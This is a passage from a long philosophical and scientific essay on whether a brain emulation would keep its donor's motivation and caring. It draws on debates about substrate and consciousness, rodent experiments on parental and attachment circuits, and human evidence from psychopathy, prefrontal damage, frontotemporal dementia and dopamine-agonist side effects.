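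Block's main evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People glimpsed twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue indicated one row just after the letters vanished, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. With no cue, they could report only three or four letters from the whole array. They seem to have seen all twelve letters but had access to only a few. If being conscious of a letter were the same as having it available for report, they could not have been conscious of the rest.

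Philosophers dispute this reading of the experiment. Even if it is correct, it mainly counts against theories that equate consciousness with access. Seeing the letters might be a process within the visual areas of the brain, and a software copy of those areas might run the same process. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few viable theories, not that it is true.

He gives less support for the claim that desire involves feeling. He says that it seems to, and that being motivated has an aversive quality. Smithies would agree that desire involves feeling, but the claim is false on the action and learning theories.

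The step to inaction is the weakest. Even Smithies, who ties desire to feeling as closely as anyone, thinks that people can be motivated without desire. Quinn's man who turns on radios is one example, and another is a person with a strict conscience, who may do his duty while taking no pleasure in the thought of it. Smithies also discusses the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's experiments on rats. Rats with raised dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. Rats with depleted dopamine could starve unless someone fed them, although they showed the usual signs of pleasure when fed. So the system that moves a rat to act is at least partly separate from whatever makes it enjoy the result. If an emulation's model of the dopamine system drives its model of the motor neurons, the robot's arm will move whether or not the emulation feels anything.

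Mandelbaum anticipates the objection that cars and calculators do things without being motivated. He replies that they do what motivated designers and users direct them to do. But an emulation would not need a user to give it a purpose, because it would have a copy of the donor's dispositions to act.

### Missing chemistry and missing feeling

The argument supports two conclusions, and they need different answers.

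One view is that the copy must include more than the wiring. Mandelbaum calls someone who accepts this, but still thinks that organisation is what matters, a "subneural functionalist". A more detailed copy could satisfy such a person, but Mandelbaum still regards the concession as very damaging, because a molecule-for-molecule copy looks unfeasible even in the medium to long term. However, there are many levels of detail between a wiring map and a list of molecules. A model might track how much oxytocin surrounds a cell without tracking each molecule.

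The other conclusion is that no software copy feels anything. Making the copy more detailed would not change this conclusion, since even a model of every molecule in the brain would still be software.

These failures would look different in the laboratory. A copy with no dopamine might sit still, as Berridge's depleted rats did, and the engineers would notice and add the missing chemistry. A copy that had all the chemistry but no feelings would get up and answer the telephone, and nobody would notice anything wrong. Mandelbaum's picture is alarming because the upload does nothing and no better scan could repair it, but missing chemistry explains only the inaction, and missing feeling explains only why repair is impossible.

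The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, replied to Mandelbaum in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He says that every discussion of emulation he has seen in three decades considered how much detail inside the neuron a copy would need, and that almost everyone expected that copying the wiring alone would not be enough. He also argues that an emulation has, by definition, the same inputs and outputs as the donor's brain, so an employer could train, pay and monitor it just like the donor. Hanson understands Mandelbaum's complaint to be that the emulation would be working with fake beliefs and fake motivations. He answers that employers do not know whether their current staff have real ones, and neither do teachers or armies.

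A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in a comment under Hanson's post that this attacks a straw man. According to the commenter, Mandelbaum claims that the dispositions to approach and avoid things, which employers rely on, require feelings, so a wiring-only upload would lack both. The commenter says he never claims that the upload would behave exactly like a person and lack only feelings, and cites a passage where Mandelbaum imagines the upload as a sickly sloth and its donor as full of energy, which is obviously a difference in behaviour. The commenter also thinks Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

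The commenter seems right about what Mandelbaum meant. Hanson's reply is still a good answer to the claim that software cannot feel, because a faithful copy would do the same things whether or not it felt anything. But it does not answer the claim about chemistry. If an emulation is defined as something that behaves like the donor, then a listless copy of the wiring alone does not count as one, and an employer cannot tell from that definition whether the machine on offer is an emulation.

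### Why some philosophers tie minds to biology

The philosophers Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have given reasons to doubt that a mind could move from cells to chips. They are often grouped together, but their reasons concern different premises.

Block's reasons bear on premise 3. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he distinguishes a system's role, meaning what causes what inside it, from its realizer, meaning what fills that role. For example, electrical relays and gears can both add two numbers. Block thinks that consciousness may require a certain sort of realizer. It needn't be made of the same material as a brain, since neurons that used different ions might do just as well, but it may have to work by similar mechanisms. A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without freezing anything, but a machine that carries out the computations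 involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning, and Block gives each possibility 50%.

The argument from origin depends on whether caring is more like reasoning or more like freezing. The acting involved in caring is not like freezing, so Block's doubt applies only to the feeling. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but an autopilot lands a real aeroplane, and an emulation connected to a telephone can really call the sister.

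Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that what a brain does puts tight limits on what could do the same job, which bears on premise 2. Besides firing, neurons respond to neighbouring cells called astrocytes and to gases such as nitric oxide that diffuse through tissue, and the chemistry that keeps neurons alive is entangled with the chemistry that carries information. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Cao says explicitly that her claim concerns the brain's functional organisation, not conscious experience, so it is compatible with the view that any system organised exactly like a brain would have the same experiences. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions. Answering a call politely might be such an ability,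 but caring about a sister for forty years, through illness and quarrels, is much closer to the mental life "in the wild" that she doubts anyone could copy.

Godfrey-Smith's reasons bear on both premises. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he criticizes a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same thing. The person keeps chatting as usual, so, the argument goes, it would be odd to suppose that their experience was fading. Godfrey-Smith denies that the chips would do exactly the same thing. Some would respond a millisecond late, these small differences would accumulate, and experience might change too. In his view, different hardware can be more or less functionally similar to a brain but never a perfect functional duplicate.

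David Chalmers, who developed the thought experiment in detail, replies that brains are noisy, so a duplicate only has to stay within the range of what the brain might have done anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation rests on the same idea. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares the two systems over a single operation. He argues that neurons change through their own activity and never respond to a stimulus the same way twice, so the differences compound over time.

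That is a good reason to expect an emulation to drift away from its donor, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop caring, because caring does not depend on millisecond precision. The donor loved her sister every day, even though she answered the telephone more slowly on some days than on others. Drift would matter if it consistently went in one direction, for instance if an error in the learning rules weakened every attachment a little each week.

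Godfrey-Smith also proposes that the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, recorded as brain waves, are central to felt experience when combined with signalling from cell to cell. He cites an experiment from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory in which fruit flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object. After the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to associate the smaller object with reward, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need to physically have something like these rhythms, which a program that only models them does not, and he concludes that conscious AI would need new hardware.

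If the rhythms help determine what a fly attends to, an emulation that left them out might get motivation wrong as well as feeling. But a program could calculate how a rhythm affects each cell and adjust the simulated cell to match. This would preserve the rhythm's influence on attention and action, though it would still be unclear whether it preserved any experience.

None of the three holds that only living things could ever be conscious. Block allows that conscious beings could be made of different materials, and Godfrey-Smith allows that a machine could be conscious if it were sufficiently like a brain. Saad argues more generally, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, that many views closely link consciousness to biology but do not come close to positing the kind of link that matters most for whether AI could be conscious.

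### The case for other materials

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness can arise in materials very different from ours. They start with a deliberately low estimate that at least a thousand species with roughly human abilities have existed or will exist in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. The chemistry of these species probably varies. For example, life that relies on sulphuric acid instead of water might make wide use of silicon alongside carbon. They argue that we would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures with our chemistry were conscious. If even a fifth of the species are conscious, that makes two hundred, and they are unlikely to all share our chemistry.

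Pober and Schwitzgebel present this argument as a replacement for the thought experiment about chips, which they think Cao, Block and Godfrey-Smith have refuted. They grant that exact human function probably requires neurons and that humanlike consciousness may require something very close to our biology. They argue only that some kind of consciousness can exist in other materials.

That concession matters for the argument from origin, because an emulation is supposed to have this particular donor's love for her sister, which is about as humanlike as a mental state can be. Learning that an alien made partly of silicon compounds probably has experiences of its own does not do much to support that claim. The alien argument answers the objection that nothing except human tissue could ever feel, but it does not establish that a human feeling can be moved into a different material.

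It does not establish that computer chips can feel either, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what to assume. Pober thinks we should assume that present chips cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise, since most materials cannot. Schwitzgebel thinks we should stay open to the possibility. Once we accept that consciousness does not require the material we are made of, he sees no good reason to exclude chips, provided that they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. A working emulation would meet that condition.

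Opinion outside philosophy is also divided. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The survey concerned AI in general, but people who think consciousness depends on organisation should find it more plausible in a faithful copy of a brain than in most AI.

### If caring comes in two halves

It is reasonable to divide caring into two parts. Functional caring is the pattern of attention, learning and action that keeps a person focused on someone else's welfare. Felt caring is the experience that goes with it, such as gladness, worry, or sadness when the other person does not call. An emulation might be reliably motivated to help people while it remained unclear whether it felt anything.

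Under the invented figures used earlier, an emulation of moderate fidelity had a 0.66 chance of caring. If that is the chance of functional caring, and Block's even odds are the chance that software with the right organisation can feel, the emulation has about a 0.33 chance of having both functional caring and feeling. Better scanning could raise the 0.66 but would not change the even odds.

Safety depends mainly on functional caring. Someone who lets an emulation run a power station needs it to keep protecting people when no one is watching, but does not need it to enjoy doing so. Sandberg's case for emulations requires less than that. For these purposes, premise 3 is fairly secure, but premise 2, about how much the copy includes, is doubtful.

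How emulations should be treated depends on the felt half of caring. Running ten thousand copies of an emulation on dull work could do serious harm if they feel as their donor did, though there may be nobody to harm if they feel nothing. Asking them would not help, because a faithful copy would say that it feels whether or not it does. An engineer who relies on the argument from origin to trust an emulation can't dismiss the same argument when the emulation complains of pain, because its complaint comes from copied circuits just as its kindness does.

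Some people would want an emulation to have both functional caring and the feelings that go with it. A widow who pays to have her husband emulated wants him to remember her birthday, but she also wants to be loved, and she might feel cheated to learn that he felt nothing when he gave her flowers. The same goes for anyone who hopes to survive by uploading, or who would be content for emulations to take humanity's place. Functional caring would keep a world of emulations orderly and its inhabitants helpful to one another, but if none of them felt anything, it is hard to see who would benefit.

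## Animal experiments that locate care in particular circuits

Biologists can study functional caring in animals by killing or stimulating chosen brain cells and observing how this changes the animal's care for its young. These experiments are the most direct evidence for premise 1, that particular brain mechanisms produce caring, though they can't show whether the animal feels anything.

### Switching parental care on and off in mice

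A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks any pup he meets. He keeps doing so for a week or more after mating, but around the time his own litter is due he starts carrying pups to the nest, grooming them and crouching over them. The same brain can produce either behaviour. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) looked for the cells that determine which one occurs.

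Researchers first checked which neurons had recently fired in mice that had just met pups. The medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus, was active in fathers and in females that cared for the pups, but not in males that attacked them. Mating also activated this region, but mostly in different cells. Between a third and a half of the cells active during parenting made galanin, a small protein that neurons use as a signal.

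To test whether the galanin cells were necessary for parental care, Wu and colleagues injected a virus carrying a toxin gene that only those cells could switch on. The toxin killed about 60% of them on average. Of 14 males that lost more than half, only 2 behaved as fathers three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates in the control group. Virgin females with similar losses cared for pups much less, and some attacked them. The damaged males moved about and fought other males as usual, although they mated less readily. Killing about 70% of another type of cell in the same region had no effect on fathering.

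To switch the galanin cells on, they then gave the cells a light-sensitive protein and shone blue light into the brain of each of six virgin males whenever he touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. With the light on, they often groomed the pups instead.

This is strong evidence that the cells help to cause parental care, but activating them does not produce all of it. The light made males groom pups without making them build nests or carry pups home, and fathers under the light groomed more but crouched less. It also made males less aggressive towards each other. Only 17% to 27% of the galanin cells had been active during parenting, so they probably include several groups of cells with different functions.

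Other experiments make it less likely that normal parenting is just a set of reflexes in an animal that wants nothing, like Quinn's man with the radios, though a sceptic might still say this of the grooming that the light set off. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) investigated how the galanin cells coordinate motivation and hormones as well as movement. In their review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, Jamieson and Kohl (2026) describe female rats that press a lever to get access to pups, sometimes more often than rats press it for cocaine. They also describe recordings from virgin female mice, whose dopamine neurons fire most when the mouse touches a pup. Silencing those neurons during contact makes the mouse worse at retrieving pups later. So pups act as a reward that drives learning, which is what Schroeder's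 theory requires of something an animal wants.

### Circuits for attack

Long Mei, Dayu Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for cells with the opposite effect. Female mice that have not yet given birth often kill other females' pups. According to NYU Langone Health, where Mei and Lin work, the team stimulated seven areas connected to the medial preoptic area to see which would make females attack. The best candidate was part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Blocking it prevented killing nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers activated it, both mothers and females without young killed pups in nearly all trials, attacking within a second, but they rarely attacked other adults. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, a review of these cells, reports that the animals' maternal behaviour returned to normal once the activating light went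 off.

The two regions inhibit each other. In a virgin female, the bed nucleus is highly active and dampens the preoptic area. After she gives birth, the preoptic area becomes more active and probably suppresses the urge to kill. Jamieson and Kohl report the same mutual inhibition in males.

For premise 1 this is good news, since there are identifiable mechanisms to copy. For premise 2 it is a worry, because a copy could contain every cell of both circuits and still get the balance between them wrong. A toy model with invented numbers shows how. Let m be the activity of the care cells and b the activity of the attack cells. Each group receives an input of its own, I, and each inhibits the other:

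dm/dt = −m + max(0, I_m − 2b)

db/dt = −b + max(0, I_b − 2m)

If both groups of cells start at zero, with I_m = 1.00 and I_b = 0.95, the care cells become more active than the attack cells and eventually silence them completely. But if the copy's engineers set I_m 10% too low, at 0.90, the attack cells completely silence the care cells instead.

A real circuit has many more inputs and may be steadier than this, but there is some evidence that strength matters as much as wiring. Jamieson and Kohl describe an experiment in which weak stimulation of one group of inhibitory cells in the medial amygdala made male mice groom pups, while stronger stimulation of the same cells could make them kill the pups.

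Serotonin's effect on care also depends on which brain region it reaches. Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, found that serotonin neurons connecting to the preoptic area promote care in mothers, while those connecting to the bed nucleus suppress interaction with pups in virgin females. An emulation with a single setting for the brain's overall serotonin level could not reproduce both effects.

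Signals from the rest of the body also affect care. Hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because neurons that respond to hunger inhibit the preoptic area. An emulation has no stomach, so its engineers would have to choose what signal these neurons receive. According to Jamieson and Kohl, hunger does not make females attack if they have already spent enough time around pups. This is somewhat reassuring, because experience seems to make care sturdier and a human donor would have had decades of it.

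### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. A bonded vole huddles with its partner and is hostile to strangers of the opposite sex, so its behavior is closer than a mouse's to caring about a particular individual. For about thirty years, oxytocin was the leading explanation of this bond. Giving voles the hormone could make them bond, and drugs that blocked its receptor could prevent bonding.

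Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested the explanation by editing the gene for the receptor. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor, and confirmed that a molecule designed to stick to it bound to nothing in the animals' brains. Each vole lived with a partner for a week, then was free to spend time with the partner or a stranger, both tethered. In groups of 8 to 27 animals, mutants of both sexes huddled more with their partners than with strangers, as normal voles did. Mutant parents also spent as much time with their pups as other parents did. The one clear deficit was in nursing. Fewer of the mutant mothers' pups survived to weaning, and those that did weighed less, perhaps because the mothers' milk did not flow properly.

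Marks (2023), in *Fresh questions about oxytocin as the 'love hormone' behind pair bonding*, concludes that a single molecule or pathway is too simple an explanation of attachment. This is consistent with Premise 1, which refers to mechanisms in the plural, but it means that an emulation's oxytocin receptors alone would not show whether it can love.

This does not show that engineers could leave oxytocin out. Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier drug studies. The drugs may have also acted on other receptors, or voles that grow up without the oxytocin receptor may develop another way to bond. The team found no increase in oxytocin or in vasopressin, a related hormone, but could not rule out other kinds of compensation. If the voles did compensate, they did so while their brains were developing. A human donor's brain developed with the receptor and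 had no need to compensate, so deleting oxytocin from a copy of it would be more like blocking the receptor in an adult vole with a drug than like breeding a vole without the receptor.

Later work found other impairments in the same mutants. Sanders, of the University of California, Berkeley, describes experiments on friendship by Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues (2025). Normal voles prefer a familiar companion to a stranger after about a day together, but the mutants took up to a week. The researchers then put established pairs into connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companion at first and mingled later, while the mutants mingled at once. Female mutants would work a lever harder to reach a mate than a stranger, but no harder to reach a friend than a stranger. They were also less aggressive towards strangers, so the receptor contributes to hostility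 as well as affection.

In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, while voles met and bonded. Females without the oxytocin receptor spent less time than normal investigating a new male, while males without it spent more time investigating a new female. Yet once these females had bonded, their brain responses to their partners became much like those of normal voles.

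An emulation with the wrong oxytocin system might still be friendly and enjoy a telephone call from the sister in the earlier examples, but treat it as no more important than a call from a stranger. A test of general warmth would miss this, so engineers would have to check, ideally in a crowd, whether the emulation still preferred the people its donor loved.

### How innate signals might train concern for others

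Rodents care for pups partly by instinct, but caring about a particular person, such as a sister, must also involve learning, because no gene can specify who she is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of how instinct and learning could combine. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, and starts life with almost no useful content. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has reactions built in by evolution and trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals.

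The steering subsystem has no access to ideas such as "sister" or "debt", which the cortex acquires during life and stores in places that the genome can't specify in advance. It can respond only to simpler cues, but concern for a sister might develop from them. A small girl is innately distressed by crying and pleased by a warm touch. Her cortex learns to predict both, and her sister's face and voice become good predictors. In time, the thought of her sister in trouble triggers a prediction of crying and some of the distress that goes with it. If she helps and the distress stops, the relief acts as a reward, so she becomes more likely to help again. Years later, she telephones when her sister is ill, even if nobody is crying.

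Nobody has traced these steps in a human brain, but mice provide a partial parallel. Virgin females are quicker to learn to retrieve pups if they live with a mother and can watch her. Jamieson and Kohl report that oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus are active during this learning, and that their connections to the auditory cortex, which comes to recognise pup calls, make the learning easier. This is at least an example of an old, deep structure helping the cortex to learn what matters.

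If Byrnes is right, a bad copy of the steering subsystem could do damage slowly. The emulation's cortex would start with everything the donor had learned about whom to love, so the emulation would probably behave well on the first day. But the wrong rewards would then retrain the cortex. The tests that Linssen and Koene suggest running straight after the upload would come too early to detect this.

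However, the evidence on parenting does not fit a sharp division. Jamieson and Kohl reject the idea that parental circuits are fixed control systems for instinctive actions, and describe a distributed network with no single "parenting centre". During pregnancy, oestradiol makes the galanin cells more excitable and progesterone makes them grow new connections. If researchers delete the receptor for either hormone from those cells, females do not become more parental in pregnancy. Repeated contact with pups also changes the deep circuits. The cortex helps put a rat's maternal actions in the right order.

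*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that adopts Byrnes's division, responds to part of this. It accepts that steering regions change, at puberty for example, but compares the changes to updating a variable in a program whose rules stay the same. New connections in the preoptic area seem to go beyond that, but the comparison is hard to test without specifying which changes would count as new rules. The preprint also tries to distance the theory from the discredited "triune brain", in which a primitive reptilian core sits beneath newer mammalian layers, by noting that the earliest vertebrates already had both subsystems. It counts compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, but the claim about compassion is a hypothesis, since the rodent experiments it cites link particular cells to thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation, not to compassion.

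### Many rare kinds of cell

The preprint's main evidence comes from cell atlases that several teams published in 2023. The teams measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells from across the mouse brain, and sorted the cells into thousands of types. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions have far more types of neuron than the cortex, which many neuroscientists had expected to have the greatest variety. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types with modest local variations, while most small divisions of the hypothalamus have types of their own.

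*Cellular Scaling Laws* describes the difference with a power law. If a region has N neurons of T types, then

T = k·N^a

where k is a constant. In learning regions a is less than 1, so a larger region has more copies of each type. In steering regions a is greater than 1. The average number of neurons per type is N/T, which is proportional to N^(1−a), so in steering regions it falls as the region gets larger. The explanation offered is that learning needs capacity, which more copies of one design can supply, while swallowing, thirst and nausea each need special machinery.

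The preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring its division of the brain, so it does not independently support his view, although the atlases are independent evidence about cells. The pattern could also have other explanations. For instance, a region might have many cell types because it releases many hormones, whether or not it trains the cortex.

Even without the theory, the pattern makes brain emulation harder, because an emulation needs a model of each type of neuron. In the cortex, modellers could record from a modest number of types and reuse the results billions of times. In the hypothalamus, they would need new recordings for almost every small division, often from cells that are hard to find. They might be tempted to use an average cell instead, which would fit worst where the cells differ most. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, killing one type of cell in a small region ruined fathering,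 while killing another type in the same region had no effect on it. A model that gave both types the same average properties would lose this difference.

Ordinary measures of accuracy might not reveal the mistake. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so an emulation that got a population of 5,000 wrong would have errors in about one neuron in 17 million, and any score averaged over the whole brain would barely change. Pathologists already face this problem. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a disease could kill 30% of a population of a few thousand neurons, enough to cause symptoms, and conventional counting methods would not detect it.

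So the parts of the brain that matter most to caring may be the hardest to copy. Copying them may still be feasible, though. The steering regions are small, so engineers could scan them in much finer detail than the cortex. The atlases sort cells by their genes, and some types with different genes may fire in much the same way. Care also tolerates some damage. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, virgin females that lost only a small share of their galanin cells remained maternal. But an emulation would be more likely to give every cell of one type the same wrong setting, which is different from losing a few cells at random.

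### From pups to people

According to NYU Langone Health, Lin cautions that it is unclear whether the preoptic area and the bed nucleus do the same jobs in humans. Brain imaging provides some evidence of similarity. Jamieson and Kohl cite studies in which infants' faces or cries activated reward regions in mothers, often more strongly for their own infant. But imaging shows only that a region is active, and nobody can repeat the toxin and light experiments on people.

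Mice tested by Wu and colleagues cared for unrelated pups, but this falls short of concern for strangers. The pup is in the cage, where the mouse can smell and hear it. A woman who sends money after reading about a famine has only the text to respond to, and she helps adults as well as children. In voles, attachment to a partner comes with attacks on outsiders, so copying a mechanism of attachment would not by itself make an emulation kind to everyone.

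Promises and principles are even further from anything a rodent does. Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would look after the friend's difficult brother, and has done it for ten years without enjoying it. He may be drawing on the same drives that make a father mouse crouch over pups, which learning has extended to cover guilt and loyalty. Or he may be acting on a belief about what he owes, and that belief depends mainly on his cortex. A copy with a fairly crude model of his hypothalamus might still keep the promise if he is acting on the belief, but if he is relying on the drives, it might stop visiting the brother even though it remembers the promise perfectly.

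## Patients and drug trials: how easily human caring changes

Some people are already roughly like that imagined copy. They remember their promises and can explain why promises matter, but other people's troubles no longer move them much. Doctors and psychologists have studied several such groups, and have also given healthy volunteers drugs that change the brain's chemistry for a few hours. These studies are the closest human counterpart to the mouse experiments, and they give some idea of what a slightly inaccurate copy of a person might be like.

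### Offenders who know the right answers

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist, scoring a person on 20 items after interviewing them at length and reading their criminal file.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, put 21 moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with high psychopathy scores, 23 offenders with lower scores and 35 healthy men. The offenders came from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Each man said whether he would take the action described.

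All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, or not to steal. In a stress test, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the two comparison groups but did not rise significantly in the psychopathic men. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

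The experiment tested only the first half of that conclusion. The evidence that the men did not care came from their crimes, their flat stress response and their diagnosis, and the checklist already counts callousness and lack of remorse towards the score. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopathic men said yes more often on average, in four cases by 20 to 40%. Fourteen men are too few to tell whether that was chance.

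Larger samples mostly support the claim about knowledge. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. But the studies all used hypothetical cases, and a person can learn the expected answers to those without caring.

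Psychopaths do seem to have some gaps in their moral knowledge. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found in three studies that psychopathy impaired judgments about frightening people but hardly affected judgments about injuring them. Other studies tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. In one experiment, offenders were told that half the items belonged in each category, and their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the items. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that this hint made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, and offenders with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy still did worse. An intelligent person can apparently work out much of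 what others would say without sharing the reaction behind it, and an emulation would inherit its donor's intelligence.

The wording of a question may matter too. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) tested 102 students and found that those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. Cima and colleagues had asked the men what they would do, which by this account is the question more likely to expose a difference. They still found none, perhaps because the groups were so small.

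A review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2025) casts further doubt on the claim that psychopaths don't care. It covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people whom clinicians had assessed with the checklist. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, 89% of the 1,672 results showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy. Studies with more statistical power found links less often, which suggests that some of the positive results were flukes.

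Counting results in this way cannot prove there is no link. Many of the tests asked people to describe their own empathy or to name the emotion on a face, and the salesman who sold the widow her alarm would probably do well at both. Still, the review makes it hard to treat a diagnosis of psychopathy as proof that somebody lacks concern. Brain injury is a better test case, because relatives can compare how the patient was before and after the injury.

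### Prefrontal damage and dementia

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the midline. It sends signals to areas in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain that produce the bodily responses in emotion, such as sweating palms.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood, by a burst aneurysm in four cases and tumour surgery in two. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt in private life, using interviews and reports from spouses and other relatives. Five patients had severe deficits in all three, and the sixth had milder ones. None of the six had a normal sweating response to emotional pictures. Yet their IQs ranged from 84 to 143,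 and earlier research had found that such patients can still state social and moral norms.

The six patients then judged 50 scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Like everyone else, the six refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. But when a personal harm would save more lives, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, their odds of approving were about five times those of either comparison group.

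Patients might approve of smothering the baby out of concern for the group, so their approval does not show that they cared less. Their relatives provide better evidence of lost concern. The scenarios do show that the loss left most answers unchanged, so an examiner who asked only about plain wrongs would have missed it.

Concern can survive memory loss. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are essential for forming memories. These patients refused to harm even one person more often than healthy people did, and measurements from the skin of their hands showed stronger emotional arousal. If memory and concern can each be lost without the other, a scanner that copied someone's memories well might still have copied their concern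 badly.

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia gradually separates caring from knowledge. The disease shrinks the front of the brain and usually changes a person's character while leaving memory relatively intact. A man may stop asking how his wife of forty years is, even though he knows she is in hospital.

*Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* describes a test of 37 patients in the early or mild stages of the disease and 30 healthy people, using scenes of deliberate and accidental harm. The patients were worse at understanding and judging what had happened, and they felt less concern for the victim. Their difficulties with planning, recognising emotions and reading other minds seemed to explain the problems with understanding and judgement but did not explain the reduced concern, which appears to be a direct effect of the disease. The loss may not be limited to concern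 for others, since *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients may be undisturbed even by losing their own jobs.

These patients judge some wrongs unusually, so the common description of them, that they can say what is wrong but no longer mind, is only roughly right. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that they often take accidental harm for intentional and regard attempted harm as permissible. People with ventromedial damage also give too little weight to intentions, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. This is useful to anyone examining an emulation, because a copy that had lost its donor's concern might still condemn theft and murder fluently but reveal the loss by seeing little wrong with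 a failed poisoning.

### Dopamine drugs and new cravings

Injury and dementia destroy wiring and disrupt chemistry together, so they cannot show whether chemistry matters by itself. Drugs are more informative because they can alter motivation while leaving nearly all of the brain's connections in place.

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine-producing cells, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine's receptors in its place. Doctors noticed that some of these patients had taken up gambling. For *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients about gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. The interviewers did not know which drugs each patient was taking. According to MDedge's coverage of an early presentation of the results, 17% of the patients on agonists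 had at least one of the disorders, compared with 7% of the others. Compulsive buying was the most common, at 7.2% against 2.9%. Binge eating showed the largest relative difference, at 5.6% against 1.7%.

Because this was a survey rather than a trial, doctors had decided who got agonists and may have given them more often to patients already at risk. A drug manufacturer supported the work, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, but the manufacturer would have had little reason to want this result.

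Later research makes it likely that the drugs are a cause. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg (15.4% against 6.9%), and the problems became more common among users over two years. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in Parkinson’s disease patients with impulse control disorders*, the risk rose with the dose. A European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that most of these behaviours were more common in current users than in people who had stopped.

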